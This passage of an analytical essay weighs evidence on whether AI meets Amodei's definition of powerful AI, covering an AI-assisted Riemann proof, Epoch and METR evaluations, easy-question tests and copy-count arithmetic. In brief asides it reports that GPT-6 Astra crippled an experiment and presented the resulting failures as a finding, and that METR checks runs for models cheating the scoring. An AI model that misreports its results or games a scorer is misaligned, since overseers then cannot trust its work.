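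Few people expected this so soon. Williams reported that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that professional forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

### How much the humans helped

Two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 involved very different amounts of human guidance. In the first, which Anthropic described in August, its staff asked Claude to work on the hypothesis and, according to Scientific American, then offered little more than encouragement, such as telling it to "believe in itself". Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, and had 60 other copies of itself vet the approaches. It produced a partial result about the proportion of zeros that lie where Riemann predicted. The number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from any of these approaches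 to the full hypothesis.

Alpöge was much more active in the successful attempt. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem and steered Claude towards a setting where he thought two ideas could be combined. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) identified that suggestion as a chain of steps called a "theta lift". On this account, a specialist chose the direction and Claude contributed one of the central ideas.

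Anthropic's models also improved between August and November, so the specialist may not explain the difference in results. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) thought Alpöge was perhaps better than anyone at getting new theorems out of AI, but could not tell how much of this was due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power. A fair test would give several mathematicians the same model and budget, and also run the model on that budget without a mathematician.

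The published successes may also overstate how often the models succeed. In August, *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026) repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get 10 solutions, though Persiflage said he did not know how good the source was. At a 2% success rate, the models would be far from solving hard problems on demand, but that would not make them worse than great mathematicians, who also leave most famous problems unsolved. The rumour is out of date, since OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

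AI can plainly prove unsolved theorems, then, but it is less clear whether it has matched the best mathematicians in other ways. In a March interview that Williams quoted, Tao said people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing kinds. The new proof may contain one of these, but nobody yet understands it well enough to tell. Great mathematicians also usually explain the proofs they find. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reported that Alpöge's attempt at a version of this proof for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

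### Programming, biology and writing

The next best evidence comes from programming. Amodei noted in January that Claude Opus 4.5 had done better on one of Anthropic's engineering interviews than any human candidate in the company's history. But an interview is a short, well-defined exercise, and writing code is only part of a software engineer's job. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and tried it on every practical task its writers could think of, using more than 20 billion tokens. They called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". This is an impression from experienced users rather than a measurement, and it compares the model with competent engineers, not the best who ever lived.

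The Riemann proof is a difficult codebase written from scratch. Williams thought its 17 million lines were probably more than all the Lean code that humans had ever written. Huxiu also credited Claude with writing con-leche, one of the programs that checked the proof, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. But a Lean proof is unusually well suited to being written by a machine, because it is finished when the checker accepts it, even if nobody can read it. Most software also has to suit its users and be written so that other programmers can change it later, and no checker can confirm either.

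Comparisons between models suggest that those better at mathematics are no longer necessarily better at programming. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked recent models on 206 tasks that they had built with 14 specialist companies, covering 11 fields. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they described it as bad at software engineering.

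The evidence for biology is weaker. Biology is one of the 11 fields in that test, but a model's overall rank compares it only with other models, not with a laureate in medicine. Amodei wrote in January that biological science was improving at a rate similar to mathematics and coding, but he gave no figures. A computer can check a proof in a day, whereas a new idea about how cells work needs experiments, so even a brilliant one would take longer to confirm. Theoretical physics is closer to mathematics in this respect, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in that field.

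Literary writing is the hardest of the three tests to judge. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make, and it produced a video with a twist ending from that single request. He found creativity, judgment and playfulness in the video (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). The video is impressive, but making a short video doesn't require sustaining characters, a plot and a style for several hundred pages, and this is only one person's opinion. The 250,000 pages of slop are weak evidence against AI's literary ability, since the same project that produced a historic proof could not produce a readable account of it. Amodei had named novels among the tasks he was less sure about.

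AI has beaten the best humans on some hard problems, but it has not been shown to beat them across most fields. Of the five fields Amodei lists, the evidence is strong for mathematics, and there is good evidence that AI meets a lower standard in programming. The case for biology, engineering and writing rests largely on impressions or on extrapolation from the other two. Some would read the Riemann proof as evidence about all five. Williams quoted the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thought it just as possible that the intelligence needed for such a proof hardly extends beyond abstract subjects, and that a model could have it and still struggle to plan a wedding.

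### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tried to measure how well models do ordinary professional work by testing them on its own. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the first full round in October. Epoch gave six leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Graders scored each piece of work against a pass-or-fail checklist of the standards they expect of human work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

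Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their output so severely that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1, after seeing many examples of Epoch's house style, designed a graph so crowded that it failed to communicate anything, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

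Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by humans.

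How much this counts against the first property depends on the task. A Nobel laureate in chemistry might also fail to match Epoch's style in a graphic, so that failure is weak evidence against a model's intelligence. The failed pilot experiment is more damaging, because a good scientist does not mistake an equipment fault for a discovery. It suggests that a model can know more than any scientist but have less of the judgment needed to use that knowledge. The sample is also narrow, since Epoch is one small organisation whose staff know exactly what they want, and any newcomer would struggle to meet their unwritten preferences.

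Epoch also had to remove one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. In an earlier experiment in February, Epoch's Anson Ho found that AI failed every task he tried to hand over from his own job, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

### Easy questions

Google researchers looked instead for failures on tasks almost anyone can do. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy to explain, easy to answer and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In one, the model has to say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The set consists of 136 original questions, each with three close variants.

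The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a family of questions counted only if the model was right every time, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them scored 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identified it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the most a model can do and hide how often it fails at something simple.

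Most of the drop from about 97% to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes fall at random, will get all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89), so only the small remaining gap could reflect a special weakness with reworded questions. The exam also uses questions chosen because models have trouble with them, so its error rate is higher than a user would see in daily life. But even a low error rate matters in long tasks. At 97% per step, a model would complete a 50-step task without a mistake only 22% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its errors.

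Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A person can have poor eyesight and still be a genius, so these errors are weak evidence against the first property, which Amodei introduces as "pure intelligence". They are stronger evidence against the second, which requires a model to watch videos and use a screen better than the most capable humans.

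On written questions, language models have nearly matched people in common sense. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions about physical and social situations, was designed so that people with a high-school education would beat language models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's makers have since crossed out their statement that humans do better than every model.

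These results also show that "better than humans at essentially everything" is a demanding standard. The phrase does not specify which humans. Beating an average person at everything would require less skill in each task than beating a laureate, but far more breadth. The phrase presumably leaves out physical labour, since powerful AI has no body. "Essentially" allows for a few exceptions, but counting mugs and telling a finding from a fault could hardly be among them. Mollick used a more modest standard, "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do with a computer. He excluded dealing with people and most actual jobs, but still judged Fable 5.2 only "almost" there. If that is right, no model in late 2026 was better than humans at essentially everything.

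### Whether an uneven profile matters

Amodei expected some of this unevenness and replied that models are advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension". If he is right, uniform progress limits how long the weaker abilities take to reach the human level, but it does not close the gap between them and the stronger ones. Suppose one ability is 5 points below the human level on some scale, another is 20 points below, and both rise by 10 points a year. The first reaches the human level in six months and the second in two years. If the second rises by only 4 points a year, it takes five years, and the profile becomes more uneven in the meantime. A forecast of one to two years therefore requires the weak abilities to be either close to the human level already or improving about as fast as the strong ones.

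Models are also improving very fast at some tasks outside mathematics and code. These include common-sense questions and ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a system explores an unfamiliar environment and works out what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said the model had used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

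Other results fit the premise badly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate scores by subject for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra's six-point gap between the two subjects is larger than its four-point overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A computer can check much of the work in programming, so a lack of good training material is unlikely to be the only cause of the gap.

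Epoch's real-work tests are a better check because they include the kinds of work at which models are weak. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% in October and GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same in November, so if the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model made no progress on these tests. Anthropic's score rose from 65% to 82% over the same period. Yet Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index with roughly equal scores. Two companies' models can therefore have the same average ability but quite different weaknesses, and a company can raise its average without improving on a weakness. Two rounds a month apart cannot establish a trend, but they are hard to reconcile with uniform progress across all abilities. "Fairly uniformly" describes the well-measured abilities better than it describes all abilities.

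The opposing view is that a system's weakest necessary ability determines what it can do. Hong and colleagues write that a score of 65% does not mean a job is 65% automated, because every piece of work behind that score would have been sent back for revision if a human had submitted it. Someone still has to read all of it and fix the mistakes. They offer this as one possible reason why AI has affected the economy less than one would expect from its test scores. The same reasoning applies to speed. If AI can instantly do nine hours of a ten-hour project, the project still takes an hour, and making the AI better at the work it already does will not shorten it further.

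This argument also predicts sudden change. Once a model becomes good enough at the last ability a job requires, no one needs to check its work, so a small improvement in the model can take the job from partly to fully automated. Hong and colleagues expect this to happen one task after another, as it did with their basic charts. The slow effects so far are therefore poor evidence that later effects will be slow.

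The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a weakness matters only if nothing else makes up for it. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the direction and the Lean checkers caught the errors, so Claude did not need a laureate's judgment about where to look or perfect reliability at each step. A model with uneven abilities can do historically important work in such a partnership. The country of geniuses would have to choose its own direction, without someone like Alpöge, and for most of its work, from running a company to writing a novel, it would have no equivalent of Lean to catch its errors.

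## Working alone at a computer for days or weeks

Three of Amodei's six properties together describe a remote employee who can use any program, work alone for weeks and operate equipment through a computer. A model that could prove famous theorems would still fail this part of the definition if it lost track of a project on the third day.

In a footnote, Amodei cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50% reliability. The estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Many forecasters extrapolate from METR's series of these estimates to predict when AI will be able to do weeks of work.

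### How METR measures the length of a task

METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a single very slow person cannot distort much.
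2. METR runs the model six times on each task, with tools for working on a computer. The tasks have clear criteria for success, so a program can score most of the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The chance is high for short tasks and falls as they get longer.
4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same at 80%.

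One can write the curve as p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, H is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The 80% horizon is H divided by 4 to the power 1/b, so if b is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With that value of b, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed at 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. The value of b differs between models, but the 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% horizon as the more useful figure for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

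A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems would not give a model a 1,000-hour horizon, because METR wants tasks that nobody can easily divide, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer or a new employee, and someone who already knew the project would be faster.

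### From four hours to a week

METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure that METR researcher David Rein explained in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). On METR's newer and larger set of tasks, the estimate is about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

To extrapolate from such a figure, one counts doublings. Going from 4 hours to a 40-hour working week is a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings. Going to a working month of about 167 hours takes 5.4. METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, which is closer to the pace of recent models. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the two rates give these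 dates:

| Length of task | Doublings from 4 hours | One doubling every 4 months | One doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 3.3 | 13 months (around the end of 2026) | 23 months (autumn 2027) |
| 167 hours | 5.4 | 22 months (September 2027) | 38 months (January 2029) |

Models have so far improved even faster than the faster rate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared this estimate with her January forecast. She had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative".

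METR published new results on 20 November. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. AI therefore reached week-long tasks at least a month earlier than the faster line in the table projected, and about a year earlier than the slower one.

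These estimates become less precise as the horizons grow. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) noted that none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours and that the choice of tasks was a large source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. The best models had also begun to solve nearly every task, so their estimated horizons depended on a few failures. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

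The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but METR again estimated how long these would take people. "About a week" is best read as between a few days and a few weeks.

This has a limited effect on the date, because an error of a factor of two in the time horizon shifts the date by only one doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the recent pace, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast by four or five months. The reanalysis did not test for one possible bias. If METR's better testers did the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter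 than they are, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate.

Equal multiples of task length may also not be equally hard for AI to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time, and instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the growth in earlier years was easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, the relationship is close to METR's assumption, so the objection applies less to the growth since Opus 4.5, although the data are sparse at the lengths that now matter.

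If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, it must double another 2.1 times to reach a working month. That would take about seven months at the recent rate and 14 months at the old one, putting the date between the middle of 2027 and early 2028. AI should therefore be able to do weeks-long tasks of the kind METR uses roughly within Amodei's window of January 2027 to January 2028.

### What 50% reliability means for a long project

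Most companies would not keep an employee who succeeds at half of his week-long assignments, and the problem gets worse when each assignment depends on the one before. Suppose a month-long project has four week-long stages. If the model has a 50% chance of completing each stage, it will finish the whole project 6% of the time. At 80% per stage, it will finish 41% of the time. To finish 80% of such projects, it would have to succeed at about 95% of the stages.

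The curve gives a rough idea of how far away that is. If b is 1, a model reaches 95% reliability only on tasks up to one-nineteenth as long as its 50% horizon, or about two hours if that horizon is 40 hours. To do week-long stages at 95%, it would need a 50% horizon of 760 hours. That is 4.2 more doublings, or 15 months at the recent rate. METR does not publish horizons at very high reliability, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects these horizons to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates.

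This arithmetic is too simple because it treats every stage as a separate gamble. A model with a 50% success rate may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others. METR found this pattern when it tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can recognize a correct answer can therefore benefit from letting the model try again. If the model has an even chance on each task in the mixed third, four attempts at every task raise the overall success rate from 50% to about 65%. Further attempts add almost nothing, because the model never solves the hardest third. For much work, recognizing a correct answer also takes nearly as long as producing one.

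People fail at long tasks too. METR's times come only from people who succeeded, and ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A fair comparison would therefore use an employee who sometimes gives up or gets the task wrong, though an employee usually knows when he is stuck and asks for help.

### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and people can do them without knowing anything about a particular company or its customers. METR writes them so that nobody needs to ask for clarification, which the worker in Amodei's definition does. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that such tasks are too unrealistic to support the conclusions people draw from METR's chart, especially that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

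METR largely agrees. It warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. In its own research, models did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR's February progress report (2026) also cited evidence that many code changes that pass a benchmark's tests would not be good enough for the project to accept.

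The November update tested judgment directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its staff's own job, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. At Epoch AI, none of the six models Hong tested met the standard for employees either.

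*Remote Labor Index* (2025) had found a similar gap in paid freelance work a year earlier. Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had done for clients, including games, architectural drawings and animated videos. Half had taken a person more than about 11 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of them, and GPT-5 at 1.7%. With GPT-5's horizon at the time and a b of 1, the curve would give it about a 17% chance at an 11-hour software task, ten times its actual score on freelance work. These results are too old to show what models could do in late 2026, but they show how badly a software horizon can predict success in other jobs.

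The most relevant recent data come from AI companies' own work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Despite the intern's success on some longer tasks, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference.

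In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the science-fiction writer and technologist Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about ordinary work. He estimated that the best models as of 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on tasks like METR's. That is 133 times his central estimate for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When he compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

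Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is his own estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement, and it lies in the range that METR calls unreliable. He also discusses the criticism that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which matters a lot for the 80% figures. If one task in five fails for reasons unrelated to the model, such as missing data or a bad idea, even a perfect worker would not get above 80% at any task length. This problem affects the 50% figures less, and the gap between the real tasks and METR's is smaller there. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a horizon of roughly three hours, about a thirteenth of the working week that METR's tasks suggest. OpenAI's results also varied greatly with the kind of work, so task length may be a poor guide to whether an agent can do a task.

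The best reply to the objection is that messy work may only lag behind. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, starting from different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by factors of ten or more. If the horizon for real research work was three hours in November 2026 and grows as fast as the horizon METR measures, it will reach 40 hours after 3.7 doublings. With a doubling every 3.6 months, that would happen around January 2028, at the end of Amodei's window. With a doubling every seven months, it would happen around January 2029. On this view, a thirteenfold gap delays the forecast by a year or two but does not refute it.

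The reply works only if the gap stays about the same size. Naam argues that it is widening, because the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections from benchmarks. One plausible reason is that developers have no automatic way to reward a model for choosing a good research question. But four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, and researchers may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved. OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often.

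METR's chart is good evidence that models will soon do weeks of well-specified software work. It is much weaker evidence that they will do weeks of work "in the way a smart employee would", as the definition requires. OpenAI's figures suggest that models will reach that point near the end of Amodei's window or after it.

### Screens and laboratory equipment

AI models have improved at using a computer about as fast as they have at software work. *OSWorld* (2024), by Xie and colleagues, contains 369 tasks on a real computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or moving information from one program to another. The model sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. When the test appeared, the best model completed 12% of the tasks, while the human testers completed 72%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% on a revised version.

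That result means a model has caught up with the human testers, who were computer science students unfamiliar with the software. Amodei's standard is the most capable humans in the world. An expert in video editing or computer-aided design works far faster and more precisely than a student who has just opened the program, and the projects in the Remote Labor Index often required such experts. The models' weak visual perception also hurts them here, because an agent that misreads a screen will click on the wrong thing.

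Amodei's requirement for equipment is easier to meet because the model only has to be able to control existing tools, with no set standard of skill. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko et al., 2023) describes Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4. Coscientist looked up how to perform two well-known chemical reactions, wrote the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, and corrected its own code after making a mistake with a heating device. People moved the sample plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

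A larger experiment followed in February 2026, when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to make a protein more cheaply, using the contents of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the production cost to 40% below the best earlier result.

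This is control of a laboratory over many rounds with a useful outcome, but the conditions were favourable. The team had chosen the goal, every experiment had the same form, and the robots returned a number that showed whether a mixture was better. People still prepared and loaded the ingredients. Most laboratories have much less automation, so a model would have to send instructions to human technicians. Amodei's definition covers this, since it includes giving directions to people among the things powerful AI does through a computer.

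## Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed

The fifth property concerns hardware more than intelligence, so readers can check it with arithmetic before powerful AI exists. Amodei ties it to projected cluster sizes for about 2027, but doesn't say which projection he uses.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

The calculation needs two approximations. First, a model performs about two operations per parameter to produce one token, where parameters are the numbers that developers adjust in training. The two operations are one multiplication and one addition, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Second, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the parameters. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters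 count.

Suppose a cluster trains a model with N parameters on D tokens in T seconds. Training takes 6ND operations, so the cluster performs 6ND/T operations a second. The finished model needs 2N operations for each token it produces. The cluster can therefore produce this many tokens a second:

(6ND/T) / 2N = 3D/T

The size of the model cancels out because a larger model takes more compute to run but also needed a larger cluster to train in the same time.

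Leading companies don't publish how much data they train on, but 50 trillion tokens is a reasonable round figure. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gives 100 days as a common length for a training run. That is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster can produce about 17 million tokens a second. If a person works at the equivalent of 10 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 1.7 million copies at human speed. It could instead run 170,000 copies at ten times human speed, or 17,000 at a hundred times.

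The number of copies and their speed thus draw on the same capacity, so one such cluster can't provide both "millions" of copies and "10–100x" human speed at once. A million copies at a hundred times human speed would need a billion tokens a second, the output of 58 such clusters. The 50 million geniuses in Amodei's thought experiment would need 29 clusters to work at human speed and 290 to work ten times faster.

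Companies can raise these numbers by training smaller models on more data. A model with half the parameters and twice the data takes the same computing power to train, but the cluster can run twice as many copies of it. A company that expects to run a model heavily has good reason to do this. The company also owns chips it did not use for training. *Counting AGIs* cites an Epoch AI finding that companies do best by splitting their computing power about equally between training and inference, so a company that stopped training could run about twice as many copies.

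### What counts as human speed

Amodei explained his speed figure in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* that *Counting AGIs* quotes. He wrote that AI systems already ran at roughly this speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models tend to be slower and better chips faster, and he thought these effects had "roughly canceled out" so far.

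The range of 10 to 100 times human speed is right for typing. A model that writes a 500-word page in 20 seconds produces about 33 tokens a second. An average typist, at 52 words a minute, would need almost ten minutes, about 29 times as long. But people who write for a living spend most of their time thinking about what to write. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that humans think at about 380 words a minute, or 8.4 tokens a second, which would make the same model only about four times as fast as a person.

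The number of copies varies by a factor of more than ten depending on the standard used. The table applies several published standards to the cluster that produces 17 million tokens a second. Two of them come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who each used theirs to estimate how many AIs a company could run.

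| Standard for one person | Tokens a second | Copies at human speed | Copies at 10 times | Copies at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1.2 | 15 million | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 1.7 | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Reading | 5.3 | 3.3 million | 330,000 | 33,000 |
| Thinking (Epoch AI) | 8.4 | 2.1 million | 210,000 | 21,000 |
| Writing, thinking and speaking together (Davidson) | 13.3 | 1.3 million | 130,000 | 13,000 |

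On the typing standard, which is close to the one in Amodei's footnote, the cluster nearly meets the lower end of his definition, with 1.5 million copies at ten times human speed. No standard in the table gives millions of copies at a hundred times human speed. The typing standard is also too generous for the work he has in mind, because it leaves out the work a biologist does when not typing, which could fill seven hours of an eight-hour day.

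All these standards assume that a model needs as many tokens as a person to do the same work, but it often needs more. Current models reason at length before they act, and they write down dead ends that a person would dismiss at a glance. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on METR's software tasks to do what takes a person an hour. A person thinks the equivalent of about 30,000 tokens in that time. To keep pace with one human programmer, GPT-5 would have to process between 28 and 280 tokens a second, and the cluster could support only 62,000 to 620,000 copies working at that speed.

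This also limits how fast a single copy can finish a job. At 100 tokens a second, a model takes 17 minutes to generate 100,000 tokens and nearly three hours to generate a million. If the job takes a person about an hour, the model is three to four times as fast in the first case and slower in the second. METR has observed that models usually finish its tasks several times faster than people, which fits the 100,000-token case. The ratio depends heavily on the work, however. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate text than a person would think while translating it, and the model that proved the cycle double cover conjecture in an hour exceeded the 10–100x range in Amodei's definition. For ordinary software tasks, "several times human speed" describes the evidence better than "10–100x".

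### Why running a model is less efficient than training it

The calculation also assumes that chips work as efficiently when they run a model as when they train it. In training, a chip processes many tokens at once. When generating text, a model produces one token at a time, and for each one the chips must fetch the model's parameters and stored data about the text so far from memory. The parts of the chip that do the arithmetic are idle for much of that time. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI assumed that inference used only 5–30% of the chips' theoretical capacity. If a cluster reached 40% in training but 10% when generating text, it could run about 430,000 human-speed copies instead of 1.7 million.

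Companies recover some of this loss by serving many users together, so that the chips fetch the parameters once for everyone. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that this gets the most out of each chip, but each user waits longer. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reports independent measurements of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model. The model produced 216 tokens a second for a single user, and about 40 a second for each of 64 simultaneous users on a slightly older chip. Together, the 64 users received about 2,600 tokens a second, 12 times as much as the single user.

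Running copies faster therefore reduces their number by more than the simple calculation implies. In that calculation, making each copy ten times faster divides the number of copies by ten, but in these measurements, making each copy about five times faster reduced the number from 64 to one, although the two tests used different chips. A company could run a small group of very fast copies for urgent work, but running the whole population that way would waste most of its hardware.

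Long inputs reduce output further. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, 3.4 million at the end of 2025, could generate running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million, one-fortieth as many, with 128,000 tokens of input. An agent in the middle of a week-long project resembles the second case because its input has to include its instructions, files and earlier steps.

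Agents often reread the same text at each step, and a company can keep the processed version in memory instead of recomputing it. This reduces computation but uses memory, which is already scarce. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reported that agents on the service OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens while people used 1.4 trillion, and that the agents were mostly rereading.

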